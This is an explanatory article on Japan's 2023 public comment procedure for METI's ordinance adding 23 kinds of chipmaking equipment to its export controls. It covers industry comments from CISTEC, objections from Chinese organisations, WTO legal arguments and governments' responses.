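# Japan's 2023 public comment procedure on export controls for chipmaking equipment

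## The draft ordinance and how the comment procedure worked

In 2023, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which writes the country's detailed export-control lists, held a 30-day public consultation on its draft export-control rule for chipmaking equipment. Under the draft, exporters would need a METI licence to ship 23 kinds of advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to any foreign country. Japanese firms such as Screen Holdings (wafer cleaning), Lasertec (mask testing) and Nikon (lithography) make several of these machines, according to Bangkok Post's *Japan tightens exports of chip gear* (2023).

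The whole process took less than four months:

- **31 March 2023:** METI published the draft and opened it to comment. The minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, explained it at a press conference the same morning.
- **29 April:** The comment period closed.
- **23 May:** METI promulgated the final ordinance.
- **23 July:** The controls took effect.

### The American and Dutch measures

The United States acted first, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule on advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers on 7 October 2022 (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Washington then asked Japan and the Netherlands for similar restrictions, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). By the end of January 2023 the press was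 reporting an agreement among the three countries. A journalist raised it with Minister Nishimura on 14 February, and said China accounted for 33% of Japanese toolmakers' overseas sales in fiscal 2021, the largest share of any country (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023).

The Dutch government set out its own plans in a letter to parliament on 8 March, citing national security, technological progress and the geopolitical situation. Like Japan, it named no destination country. This account comes from *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その１―全般）* (2023), a comment on the draft by the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a non-profit body that advises Japanese exporters.

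All three governments were concerned with the machines because of what the chips made with them can do. Two of the same lawyers, 中川 and 張 (2023), wrote in an earlier Japanese note, *日本の新たな半導体輸出規制改正の概要とその影響*, that the listed equipment is indispensable for making the high-performance chips in supercomputers and AI systems. They also thought Japan's way of choosing the items was highly unusual. METI had until then added goods to its lists after international forums agreed on them, but this time it did not wait for an agreement. The main forum for this kind of equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries decide by consensus which arms and dual-use goods to control. CISTEC observed that agreement there had become difficult because Russia is a member.

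### Why an ordinance was enough

Japanese export control has four layers, each more detailed than the one above it. The top layer is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which requires exporters to get a licence for sensitive goods (Article 48(1)) and sensitive technology (Article 25(1)). Two cabinet orders, the Export Trade Control Order and the Foreign Exchange Order, form the second layer and name the broad types of goods and technology. The third layer is a METI ordinance, the goods ordinance, which gives the technical specifications that determine whether a particular machine needs a licence. METI's circulars form the lowest layer and define terms and set licensing procedure.

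The Export Trade Control Order already had an entry for chipmaking equipment. Row 7 of its first appended table lists equipment for making or testing semiconductors (item 16) and masks, the plates that carry a circuit's pattern (item 17). The row covers only products that meet the specifications in Article 6 of METI's goods ordinance. The amending ordinance, METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023), adds the new items to that article. Nakagawa and colleagues count ten categories of chipmaking equipment before the change and 33 after it.

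METI could therefore act alone. The cabinet did not amend either order, and parliament did not amend the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, although many accounts say Japan amended it in 2023. By contrast, a new ban on industrial exports to Russia, which Nishimura announced at the same press conference, required a cabinet decision because it amended the Export Trade Control Order.

The draft covered 23 machines and, under Article 6, their components and accessories, including spare parts. METI also added software designed for using the new machines. Technology for designing or manufacturing the new items came under control automatically because existing provisions of the ordinance refer back to Article 6, as METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) explains. METI sought comments on amendments to three circulars alongside the ordinance.

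### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

A ministry that wants to issue an ordinance normally has to consult the public first. The rules are in Chapter VI of the Administrative Procedure Act, which the government publishes in English through Japanese Law Translation. They work as follows:

1. The ministry publishes the draft and related materials and invites comments from the general public (Article 39(1)). The draft must be concrete and clear, and must cite the law it rests on (Article 39(2)).
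2. It leaves at least 30 days for comments, starting from the date of the notice (Article 39(3)).
3. It must "sufficiently consider" the comments that arrive in time (Article 42).
4. When it promulgates the ordinance, it publishes the comments, the outcome of its consideration, any differences between draft and final text, and its reasons (Article 43(1)). It may summarise the comments if it makes the originals available elsewhere (Article 43(2)).

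METI accepted comments from 31 March to 29 April, which is 30 days counting both dates and the minimum the Act requires. The Act makes exceptions for urgent orders and lets ministries set a shorter period if they have compelling reasons, but METI used neither provision.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' guidance to ministries, *行政手続法第６章に定める意見公募手続等の運用について* (2006), recommends that they consider extending a comment period that includes a long holiday, such as the Golden Week break in late April and early May. Companies may otherwise not have enough working time to prepare a submission. METI's deadline fell on the first day of Golden Week, so the holiday took up almost none of the 30-day comment period.

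According to Baker McKenzie (2023), anyone could comment through the government website, by email or by post. Foreigners could comment too, but the 2006 guidance makes Japanese the normal language for comments. It suggests that ministries consider accepting other languages when foreign companies have a stake, provided that a Japanese translation follows promptly.

METI had to consider the comments but did not have to adopt them, and the Act does not provide for a second round. METI's answers were due at about the same time as the final ordinance, so nobody could reply to its reasoning before the text was settled. But METI had to publish its reason for rejecting a proposal, in enough detail for an ordinary reader to follow. Under the guidance, ministries should also not issue an order immediately after the deadline, because people would then doubt that anyone had read the comments. METI issued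 the ordinance 24 days after the deadline.

### The 23 items

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, repeating a handful of processes many times. METI grouped the new items by process. The examples below follow CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) and the ordinance. EUV is extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers use to print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips.

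| Process | Items | What it does | Examples from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Removes residues, oxides and dirt from the wafer between steps | Tools that strip copper oxide in a vacuum |
| Deposition | 11 | Lays down thin films of metal, insulator or crystal | Tools that deposit cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium |
| Annealing | 1 | Heats the wafer so that metal flows and fills gaps | Vacuum annealers for copper wiring |
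| Lithography | 4 | Projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | Immersion exposure machines; coating and developing tools for EUV |
| Etching | 3 | Cuts away material to leave the pattern in a layer | Tools that cut very deep, narrow holes |
| Inspection | 1 | Finds defects | Tools that check EUV masks |

Five of the 23 items are used only for EUV lithography. One is the pellicle, which is not a machine but a thin cover that keeps particles off the mask.

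Most of the entries depend on numerical thresholds. The entry for immersion lithography covers optical machines that expose a wafer one area at a time, with a light source of 193 nanometres or longer. Such a machine needs a licence if its wavelength in nanometres, multiplied by 0.25 and divided by the numerical aperture of its lens, is 45 or less. This figure is roughly the width, in nanometres, of the narrowest line the machine could print in a single exposure under ideal conditions. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and a wider cone allows a finer pattern.

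For the standard 193-nanometre laser, wavelength times 0.25 is 48.25, so the aperture must be at least about 1.07 for the machine to fall under the entry. The aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. Immersion machines exceed that limit by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Their aperture is typically 1.35, and dividing 48.25 by 1.35 gives about 36. The formula therefore covers immersion machines and excludes the earlier dry ones, although it does not refer to water.

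A single "item" can also contain many sub-entries. The first deposition entry, which CISTEC's overview describes as equipment for plating cobalt "and so on", has ten in the ordinance as issued, several with their own temperature and pressure ranges.

The American rules of October 2022 put deposition equipment on the US control list under the number 3B090. CISTEC estimated that Japan's first deposition entry alone covered about 95% or more of 3B090, and that the other ten deposition entries had no counterpart there. Japan's list was therefore longer on deposition, but its controls were not necessarily stricter overall. As CISTEC pointed out in its comment, the United States also restricted exports for advanced chip production in China, whether or not the equipment was listed. Japan's draft relied only on a list. A machine that met the specification needed a licence whoever the buyer was, and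 the draft added no new restriction on other machines.

### Two licensing tracks

Exporters would need a licence for every destination, but getting one would be far easier for 42 countries and territories. For these, they could use general types of bulk licence, which cover many shipments with a single permission. For the remaining 160 or so, including China, METI would normally examine each export and issue an individual licence.

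CISTEC's overview shows how METI arrived at its list of 42 countries and regions. METI started with the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removed Russia and Japan, and added Taiwan and Singapore. The total matches Wassenaar's membership by coincidence. China is not a Wassenaar member, and Chinese organisations objected to the list in their comments.

Nakagawa and colleagues describe a third type of licence, the specific bulk licence, which covers repeated exports to one established customer. Companies could apply for it even for exports to China, but Baker McKenzie notes that it was not available for 13 destinations, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its usefulness depended on how willing METI was to grant it. 中川 and 張 thought METI might refuse both specific bulk and individual licences for Chinese companies already on American blacklists.

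The rules for technology were tighter. A company sending technology for designing or manufacturing the new items could use only the specific bulk licence or an individual licence, even when the recipient was in the United States.

### The minister's case

Nishimura said the measure was meant to prevent military use. He argued that advanced chips in military hands could threaten international peace and security, and that Japan, as a leading maker of the equipment, had a responsibility to control it. He also said that Japan would work with its partners to add the new controls to the Wassenaar lists. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the ministry's English record for 31 March, shows that reporters pressed him mostly on China.

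He answered that Japan was not targeting any particular country, and that the measure was not intended to "keep step with, or follow suit with" the American rules, which differed in content. He was formally right, since the draft named no target. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a translation by a Washington research institute, also stresses that the controls apply regardless of destination. But his opening statement had listed other countries' recent controls on chipmaking equipment among the reasons for the measure, and the licensing rules set a stricter procedure for exports to China. Japanese reporters were not persuaded. When the final ordinance came out in May, Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) described it in the headline as made with exports to China in mind, and reported that Japan had aligned itself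 with the United States.

Nishimura also denied that this was an embargo. METI would permit an export as usual if it found no risk of military use. Exporters therefore depended on how METI would judge that risk. When a reporter asked what officials would look for in applications for China, Nishimura repeated that they would check strictly for military use. Based on the ministry's conversations with Japanese companies, he expected the overall effect on them to be limited, but he gave no figures.

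## What Japanese industry asked for

On 28 April 2023, the day before the comment period closed, CISTEC sent METI a comment on the draft. CISTEC supported the controls, calling them "epoch-making", and made 14 requests about how METI should explain them, apply them and coordinate them with other governments. In a second document, it commented on the wording of individual items.

### What CISTEC welcomed

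CISTEC compared the draft favourably with the American rules of October 2022. Those rules included an end-use control, which makes the need for a licence depend on what the buyer will do with a product. Even a supplier of ordinary, unlisted parts therefore had to find out what its customer's factory produced. CISTEC had written in *米国による対中輸出規制の著しい強化について（改訂2版）* (2022) that no earlier change to US export rules had affected Japanese and other companies' business as much.

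METI's draft relied on a list instead. A manufacturer can compare its machine with a published specification without asking the buyer anything, and CISTEC praised this approach as clearer and less work. It also thought METI had more or less limited the list to chokepoints, rather than adding everything that might help to make advanced chips. CISTEC liked the bulk licences for 42 destinations because they covered South Korea and Taiwan, so the controls would not hold up trade within the supply chain that allied countries were building.

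### Joint action and the reasons for it

CISTEC was less happy with how METI had presented the measure. In June 2021 an advisory subcommittee had recommended that small groups of countries with the same technology and policy aims should set export controls together. It had also advised METI to be cautious about acting alone, because unilateral controls may not work and can put a country's own companies at a disadvantage. CISTEC saw the draft as a first step towards such joint controls. But METI had told the press that Japan considered the measure necessary and that each country made its own judgement, which sounded unilateral. CISTEC was "somewhat puzzled" by this and suspected that METI had concentrated on denying that it was following Washington. It suggested that METI could announce that the United States, the Netherlands and perhaps the EU were expected to take similar steps.

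CISTEC also asked that allies settle the content of future controls in advance and announce them at the same time. Its model was the G7's coordinated sanctions on Russia. CISTEC blamed much of the recent friction on the United States having acted first. Washington had applied its rules to exports from allied countries, so it appeared to be forcing those countries to follow. American toolmakers, restricted before their competitors, suspected Japanese and Dutch companies of taking their customers.

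CISTEC argued that the rest of the G7 and other countries and regions in the chip supply chain should adopt the same controls as Japan. The machines were in wide circulation, and media in Hong Kong and South Korea were reporting a surge in inquiries about second-hand Japanese equipment. When METI proposed controls on further items in April 2024, it did stress joint action, saying that several countries had already taken similar measures and that competition would remain fair. CISTEC linked this explanation to a report that the advisory subcommittee had published two days earlier.

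CISTEC also raised the structure of Japan's control list as a coordination problem. The EU groups controlled goods by type of product, and many Asian countries have copied its numbering. Japan groups them by the international forum that agreed to control them. METI and industry groups had worked on changing this, but the project stalled because METI held that the list should mirror the forums. The draft put 23 items that no forum had agreed on into the row for Wassenaar goods. CISTEC took this as a first step towards grouping by product and asked METI to reopen the talks.

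CISTEC also asked METI why it was acting now. It asked which technical developments had made the machines a military concern, what military capabilities they might strengthen, and what had changed in the security environment. The "advanced" chips in question were based on technology already five or six years old, and manufacturers had been selling the machines worldwide without a licence. CISTEC described the machines as "foundational" technology, meaning mature products already in circulation, rather than "emerging" technology. It believed that Japan had not controlled such products in this way before.

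In the version of its comments on its website, CISTEC observed that the Wassenaar Arrangement aims to prevent excessive build-ups of arms and to keep weapons from terrorists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to have export controls, is about non-state actors. Neither deals with a major power that tries to change the international order by force. CISTEC thought that the new controls were meant to deter such powers, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown how damaging it is to react only afterwards. In the statement of purpose it issued with the final ordinance, METI repeated the minister's March explanation almost word for word and did not say what had made the security environment more severe.

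### Proving that chips will have no military use

Because METI used a list, exporters did not have to investigate the end use to know whether they needed a licence. But the end use still mattered when they applied for one, since METI would approve an export only if it saw no risk of military use. CISTEC argued that exporters often could not assess this risk, because it depends on where the chips end up and the machines themselves do not go into weapons. CISTEC expected the chips' military uses to be mainly in command, communications, computing and surveillance systems.

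Suppose a Japanese company has an order from a Chinese chipmaker for a machine that deposits tungsten. The machine meets the specification, so the company applies for an individual licence. It can tell METI that the buyer will use the machine in a chip factory, but this does not show whether the armed forces will use the chips. The company therefore asks the chipmaker which chips the factory will make and who will buy them. Even a cooperative chipmaker may not know where its products end up, particularly if it sells through distributors.

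The buyer may also be legally unable to answer. According to CISTEC, Chinese export-control and data-security laws treat information about end uses and end users as "important data", which needs official approval before it can leave the country. China was also restricting foreigners' access to information about companies. The exporter might therefore receive an incomplete or late answer, or none. It cannot ship without a licence, so the missing information could delay or block the sale even if the factory makes only civilian chips.

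METI later gave some indication of how it views a buyer's silence. In 2025 it revised a guideline that helps exporters of unlisted goods judge whether a sale is clearly harmless. Under the revised guideline, if the buyer is reluctant to give information about the final use, the exporter should presume there is no clear explanation. The wording does not distinguish a buyer with something to hide from one obeying Chinese law. A commenter asked METI to add similar examples to the checks on weapons of mass destruction that exporters of listed goods make before applying. METI replied in its published answers that exporters should consult the guideline's examples for those checks too.

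CISTEC asked METI not to demand excessive research from exporters, and to decide cases using information shared by allied governments. Shared information would help where companies have no lawful way of getting the facts, but METI might then refuse a licence on evidence that the exporter could not see.

The American end-use rule is burdensome, but it avoids part of this difficulty. US officials treat advanced chip production in China as reason enough for refusal, so nobody has to trace the finished chips to military users. CISTEC guessed that the US government had designed the rule this way because military use was so hard to establish.

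### Spare parts, older chips and allied factories

Because the draft also covered parts, a blanket refusal of licences would have stopped Japanese companies from supplying parts or technical support for machines they had already sold. It might also have forced them to cancel orders they had already taken. CISTEC accepted that METI could not approve exports while a military concern remained, even for old machines. It asked METI to consider the state of each contract and to agree on similar treatment with the Dutch government, which faced the same problem.

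Some of the 23 items can also make older, less advanced chips. CISTEC understood that METI could not always write a specification that separated this use from advanced chipmaking. But Japan had not previously put equipment for older chips under list control, because it considered the military risk low. The draft would considerably tighten controls on these sales, even if METI approved most applications. CISTEC wanted officials to judge each application on its circumstances.

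The draft also required licences for exports to factories in China run by Japanese and other allied companies. Under the American rules, officials would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese-owned plant, but they reviewed applications for allied companies' factories case by case, considering the level of technology, the end user and the company's compliance record. CISTEC asked Japan and its allies to follow a common policy on these factories. It also asked METI for an office where companies could discuss problems in person.

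### A list of risky buyers

CISTEC suggested that METI publish the names of organisations it considered dangerous, instead of making every exporter investigate its customers. It argued that such a list would be clearer and more predictable than rules about end use, and would work better as controls spread to mature electronics, which are hard to define by detailed specifications.

CISTEC did not think Japan could simply copy the United States' Entity List, which names organisations that threaten American security or foreign-policy interests. If a Japanese exporter turned away a buyer because of a foreign government's list, the buyer's country might accuse the exporter of breaking that country's laws. With a Japanese list, the exporter could at least point to its own government's decision. CISTEC saw no need for new legislation, since METI already kept a Foreign User List for weapons of mass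 destruction and had banned exports to named Russian organisations.

Japan took a step in this direction by reforming its catch-all controls, which can require a licence for unlisted goods when the use or the user raises concern. The government issued the reform on 9 April 2025, and it took effect on 9 October. Previously, exporters selling unlisted goods to most countries outside the closest group of partners needed a licence on conventional-weapons grounds only if METI told them to apply. They now have to check the use and the user themselves if they sell certain specified items. The reform also extended the Foreign User List to organisations linked with conventional weapons.

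CISTEC called the new list a long-standing industry request that the government had accepted. CISTEC thought METI had taken up many of its January 2024 proposals, and did not mention its own April 2023 comment.

The reform changes little for sellers of chipmaking equipment. The 23 items were already under list control, and the new checks apply to machines below the thresholds only if their customs codes are among the specified items. One commenter understood that chipmaking and inspection equipment was not among them, and asked about parts such as the robots that move wafers inside the machines. METI did not dispute this, and replied that exporters should go by the customs codes and that parts without a specified code were outside the new checks. The specified items do include integrated circuits.

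The Foreign User List also gives exporters less certainty than CISTEC wanted in 2023. METI warned that a sale to a buyer not on the list may still be unsafe, and that exporters must still apply if they have other information suggesting a risk. CISTEC asked METI to name as many organisations of concern as possible, and METI said only that it would bear the request in mind. CISTEC argued that exporters of listed goods should also be careful with organisations on the Foreign User List, and suggested adding this to METI's compliance standards.

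METI has continued to use list control for the machines themselves. In January 2025 it proposed tighter restrictions on items including chip testing and measurement equipment (CSIS, *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*).

### Exemption from the American rules

CISTEC's last major request concerned the American foreign direct product rule, and METI could not grant it alone. Under this rule, the United States applies its export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A machine that a Japanese company builds in Japan and sells to China can therefore need an American licence as well as a Japanese one.

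Washington had used the rule against Huawei and its subsidiaries, and then much more widely against Russia. For Russia, it exempted 38 countries, including Japan, that had committed to substantially similar controls. It gave no such exemption when it applied the rule to Chinese chips and supercomputers in October 2022. By March 2023, one version of the rule covered 55 Chinese organisations and required a US licence for a wide range of products made with American technology or software if any of those organisations was involved.

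CISTEC wrote that the rule was expensive even for companies that turned out not to need a licence. They had to work out whether American equipment, technology or software had gone into their products, and the US authorities had no advice office in Japan. Many paid American law firms instead, which used up money and staff they needed to comply with Japanese law. Mistakes could also be expensive, as the Commerce Department had just fined a company about $300 million for breaking the rule.

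CISTEC asked METI to negotiate an arrangement like the one for Russia. Under this arrangement, allied countries would introduce substantially similar controls at the same time, and the United States would not apply the rule to exports from those countries. CISTEC did not object to the United States using the rule against countries of concern.

The United States later exempted Japan from part of its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more foreign direct product rules in December 2024. One covers certain chipmaking tools going to China, Macau and other countries of concern. The other covers a wider range of equipment for named organisations involved in advanced chip production.

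The Bureau presumed that practically every integrated circuit in the world had been made with at least one American tool, so these rules could cover a foreign machine containing a single chip. But the Bureau generally excluded exports from 33 countries. CISTEC's *米国が一段と強化した対中半導体関連規制（第3弾）を発表（24.12.31施行）* (2025) noted that these included Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

The exclusion resembles what CISTEC had asked for, but the Bureau did not attribute it to Japanese industry. The Bureau's stated reason was that the governments concerned belonged to multilateral export-control forums and had the power to control the key equipment themselves. For the rule on certain tools, the Bureau also excluded exports from any other country with equivalent controls.

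Japanese companies got only a partial exemption. It does not cover exporters in Japan whose parent company is in China, and it applies to the December 2024 rules, not the October 2022 rules that had prompted CISTEC's complaint. It also depends on where the export starts, so a Japanese company's subsidiary outside the 33 exempt countries may still need an American licence for some equipment.

Japan was still on the list of excluded countries on 15 December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), an online copy of the regulation. Its status in 2026 is unconfirmed.

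### Equipment makers and other trade bodies

CISTEC published its submission on its website. No published comments on the draft are known from SEMI (the international trade association for the chip supply chain), the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan or individual manufacturers. They may still have filed some, since senders do not have to publish their comments and METI can publish summaries instead.

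Some manufacturers did speak to the press. In April 2023, Chiang and Ke reported in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES Asia that around ten Japanese suppliers would be affected, including Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen (*Japanese semiconductor equipment makers worse hit by export controls than western peers*). Unnamed suppliers complained that Japan's rules were more ambiguous than the American ones and said they needed to learn how METI would apply them.

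CISTEC had praised the draft for its clarity, but it was comparing a list with an end-use rule, and its separate submission on individual items shows that it, too, found parts of the list unclear. The suppliers also had more at stake in China than their foreign competitors. Chiang and Ke cite 2021 trade figures showing that China took 39% of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment, compared with 26% of American and 12.5% of Dutch exports.

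## What Chinese organisations and foreign governments said

On 28 April 2023, the day CISTEC sent in its comment, Chinese organisations announced three filings of their own opposing the draft:

- The China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA), which has 900 members, commented on the 23 items one by one.
- The China Chamber of Commerce for Import and Export of Machinery and Electronic Products (CCCME), which has more than 10,000 member companies, sent a written objection after consulting members.
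- The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT) filed jointly with the China Chamber of International Commerce.

China News Service (2023) carried all three public statements in full. South China Morning Post's *China's chip trade group warns of 'resolute countermeasures'* describes CSIA and CCPIT as state-backed. The statements only summarise the filings, whose full texts are not known to be public. CSIA reduced its comments on 23 items to three bullet points, so its detailed drafting objections are unknown. CSIA and CCCME wrongly described the draft as an amendment to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

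### Scope and wording

The China Semiconductor Industry Association called the list too broad and said it far exceeded the internationally accepted one. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade said the draft went beyond other countries' controls and covered items that the Wassenaar Arrangement explicitly leaves uncontrolled, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business groups oppose Japan's semiconductor exports revision* (2023).

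They were right that the draft went beyond the Wassenaar list, and METI acknowledged this when it described the measure as complementing Wassenaar. But Wassenaar members may control more than the common list requires, so the draft did not break the arrangement's rules.

CCPIT did not name the items it had in mind in its public statement, but immersion lithography machines may be among them. The Wassenaar list and METI's draft both cover machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, but the Wassenaar formula for feature size multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and METI's by 0.25. For a typical immersion machine, with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the Wassenaar formula gives about 50 nanometres and METI's about 36, so the machine meets only the Japanese threshold.

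Whether Japan went further than other countries depends on the machine. Most of Japan's deposition entries had no counterpart on the American list, although the American end-use rule could also restrict unlisted equipment. In lithography, the Dutch rule issued in June 2023 covered only immersion machines that could align successive layers of a chip to within 1.5 nanometres. METI's draft had no such limit. CISTEC had suggested limiting the Japanese entry by alignment accuracy too, with a future international agreement in mind.

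CSIA also warned that ambiguous wording could disrupt supplies for "mature" processes, the older production methods that still make most of the chips in cars and household appliances. CISTEC had a similar worry about older chips and pointed to ambiguities in individual entries. It asked whether the entry for EUV coating and developing tools excluded tools also used with older 193-nanometre light. It asked METI to define "etching selectivity", which is how much faster a process removes one material than another, and to specify the film thickness, cobalt content and chip designs covered by the cobalt-plating entry. A broad reading of any of these entries could cover tools used for older chips, so CSIA's complaint had some basis.

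### Military use and official discretion

CCPIT argued that chipmaking equipment cannot itself be diverted to military use, and that the chips it makes generally go into consumer electronics. METI, however, was concerned about the chips rather than the machines, and Japan already controlled ten categories of chipmaking equipment for the same reason.

A country can accept CCPIT's point that most chips go into consumer electronics and still want to stop the minority that reach armed forces. But Nishimura had given no example of a military system that used chips made on the newly listed machines, so outsiders could not judge how large that minority was or how much it mattered.

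CCCME's *Solemn Statement from China Chamber of Commerce* argued that vague specifications and unclear rules on easier licensing would give Japanese officials "excessive discretion", and that companies in both countries would face higher costs and more uncertainty. This was one of the better-founded Chinese criticisms, since Nishimura had not said how officials would judge the risk of military use. A Chinese chipmaker with mostly civilian customers could not tell from the draft whether a few sales to a defence contractor would lead officials to refuse a licence.

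Giving METI less discretion might not have helped Chinese buyers, however. The list covered some tools for older chips, and METI needed discretion to approve those sales case by case.

CCPIT also complained that Japan had prepared the measure hastily and ignored companies' views. METI had allowed only the minimum 30 days for comments, which supports the complaint about haste. But the comment period was still open, so it was too early to say that Japan had ignored companies.

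### Losses for Japanese suppliers

CSIA warned that Japanese toolmakers would lose revenue in China, have less to spend on research and become less competitive. Zhang Wei of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation said that China accounted for about 20 to 30% of major Japanese toolmakers' sales. The academy put Japan's 2022 exports of chipmaking equipment to mainland China at 820 billion yen ($5.9 billion), almost double the American figure. Both estimates appear in Asia News Network's *China blasts Japan over export curbs on 23 types of chipmaking technology* (2023).

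The same article implies that the controls led Tokyo Electron to forecast a 23% fall in annual revenue. But chipmakers around the world were then cutting investment because of a slump in memory chips, so the forecast is little evidence of the ordinance's effect. Tokyo Electron's business in China soon grew, and by the end of 2023 the country provided more than 40% of its revenue, as Chinese chipmakers bought large amounts of equipment for older processes. Some companies may have lost individual sales, but the broad decline that CSIA predicted did not occur in the first months of the controls.

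### The trade-law argument

CCPIT and CCCME both accused Japan of breaching World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. They based this on the general bulk licences, which were available for 42 destinations but not for China. CCPIT said this breached two obligations in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods.

Article I requires **most-favoured-nation treatment**. If a WTO member gives an advantage to goods going to one country, it must give the same advantage to similar goods going to every other member. The article expressly covers export rules and formalities. A bulk licence saves time and paperwork, so it is probably an advantage. Nishimura answered that the controls applied to all regions, but this does not settle the matter, because the procedure still differed by destination.

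Article XI of the GATT bans quantitative restrictions. Members may tax exports, but they may not prohibit or restrict them by other means, and the article names export licences as an example. Licensing can breach the rule even if officials never refuse an application. In 1988, after the European Economic Community complained about an earlier Japanese system for chip exports, a GATT panel found that delays of up to three months in issuing licences were themselves a restriction.

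China therefore had a reasonable case under both articles. Japan's defence would have been the security exception in Article XXI, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Outside the field of nuclear materials, the action must either:

- relate to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment; or
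- take place in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

Governments disagree about who decides whether these conditions exist. The United States holds that each member judges for itself. A WTO panel rejected this view in a report circulated on 5 April 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia over the transit of goods. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It gave governments more freedom to decide which interests were essential and what was necessary to protect them, provided they acted in good faith. Russia won because the panel found that its conflict with Ukraine was an emergency. In December 2022, other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because the international tensions it cited were not serious enough.

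Tu Xinquan, a WTO specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Asia News Network that Japan could not meet the test. In Tu's view, there was no emergency between China and Japan because they had close economic ties, and the equipment trade was purely commercial. The first point seriously weakens any defence that relies on an emergency. Japan could instead argue that the machines indirectly supply a military establishment, because armed forces use some of the chips they make. It would then have to show that "indirectly" covers machines whose chips are sold to a military, and the word's scope is unsettled.

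The closest case to this one is a WTO dispute that ended without a ruling. South Korea brought it after Japan began requiring individual licences instead of bulk ones in 2019 for three chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. South Korea withdrew the case on 23 March 2023, according to The Legal 500's *Country Comparative Guides 2023*, eight days before METI published its draft on chipmaking equipment.

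### China's request at the WTO

China raised the chip controls at the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods on 3 and 4 April 2023. It asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands whether they had made the agreement reported in the press. If so, it wanted them to notify the WTO of the agreement and the measures that followed, so that other members could review them. *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify* (Feng, 2023) reported that China suspected the three countries had kept the terms quiet because they knew the agreement broke WTO rules.

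*China strongly criticizes US over its use of national security measures* (Kanth, 2023) describes replies from the United States, Japan and the European Union, none of which confirmed an agreement. The United States said the council was the wrong place to discuss national security. Japan said it had long run strict export controls, consistent with WTO agreements, to maintain international peace and security. The European Union, answering for the Netherlands, said EU law lets member states add national controls on security grounds.

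Chinese state media made a stronger claim, that China had filed a lawsuit against Japan at the WTO. Global Times' *China lodges lawsuit at WTO against Japan over semiconductor export control measures* (2023) and CGTN's *China urges Japan to rectify actions on semiconductor export curbs* (2023) both attributed the news to the commerce ministry. Neither Kanth nor Feng mentions a lawsuit. A WTO case begins with a written request for consultations, which the WTO circulates to its members. On 12 December 2022, China made such a request over the American chip controls, published as WTO's *United States* (2022). No equivalent request against Japan is known. The two outlets probably mistook the question in the council for a legal complaint.

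The WTO's Appellate Body has had no working quorum since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to it. METI (2025) notes that Japan joined an interim appeal arrangement in March 2023. China also belongs to it, but the United States does not. China could therefore have obtained a final ruling against Japan more easily than against the United States, but it is not known to have sought any ruling on the ordinance.

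### What governments said

The Chinese government responded in press statements. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Japan of trying to "politicize, instrumentalize, and weaponize" trade and technology, according to Taipei Times (2023). On 4 April the commerce ministry said Japan was harming China "under the coercion of a certain country", meaning the United States. It said it hoped Japan would correct its course, but threatened "decisive measures" if Japan persisted (Asia News Network's *China concerned about Japan's planned export restrictions* (2023)).

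When METI issued the final ordinance on 23 May, China's commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls and said Japan had disregarded industry's reasonable demands. The ministry reserved the right to take its own measures. Silicon UK's *China Urges Japan To Drop Chip Export Restrictions* reports that the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, then urged Japan to halt the controls.

On 31 March, South Korea's trade ministry said it expected minimal impact on Korean companies, because they already imported equipment smoothly under Japan's existing controls and the new ones were also meant to prevent military use. It planned to discuss any problems in the two countries' regular talks on export control, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Equipment Export Restrictions*. The expectation of minimal impact was reasonable for factories in South Korea, which was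 one of the 42 favoured destinations. But Samsung and SK Hynix also had large memory-chip factories in China, and shipments there would need individual licences. The ministry did not address those factories in its published remarks.

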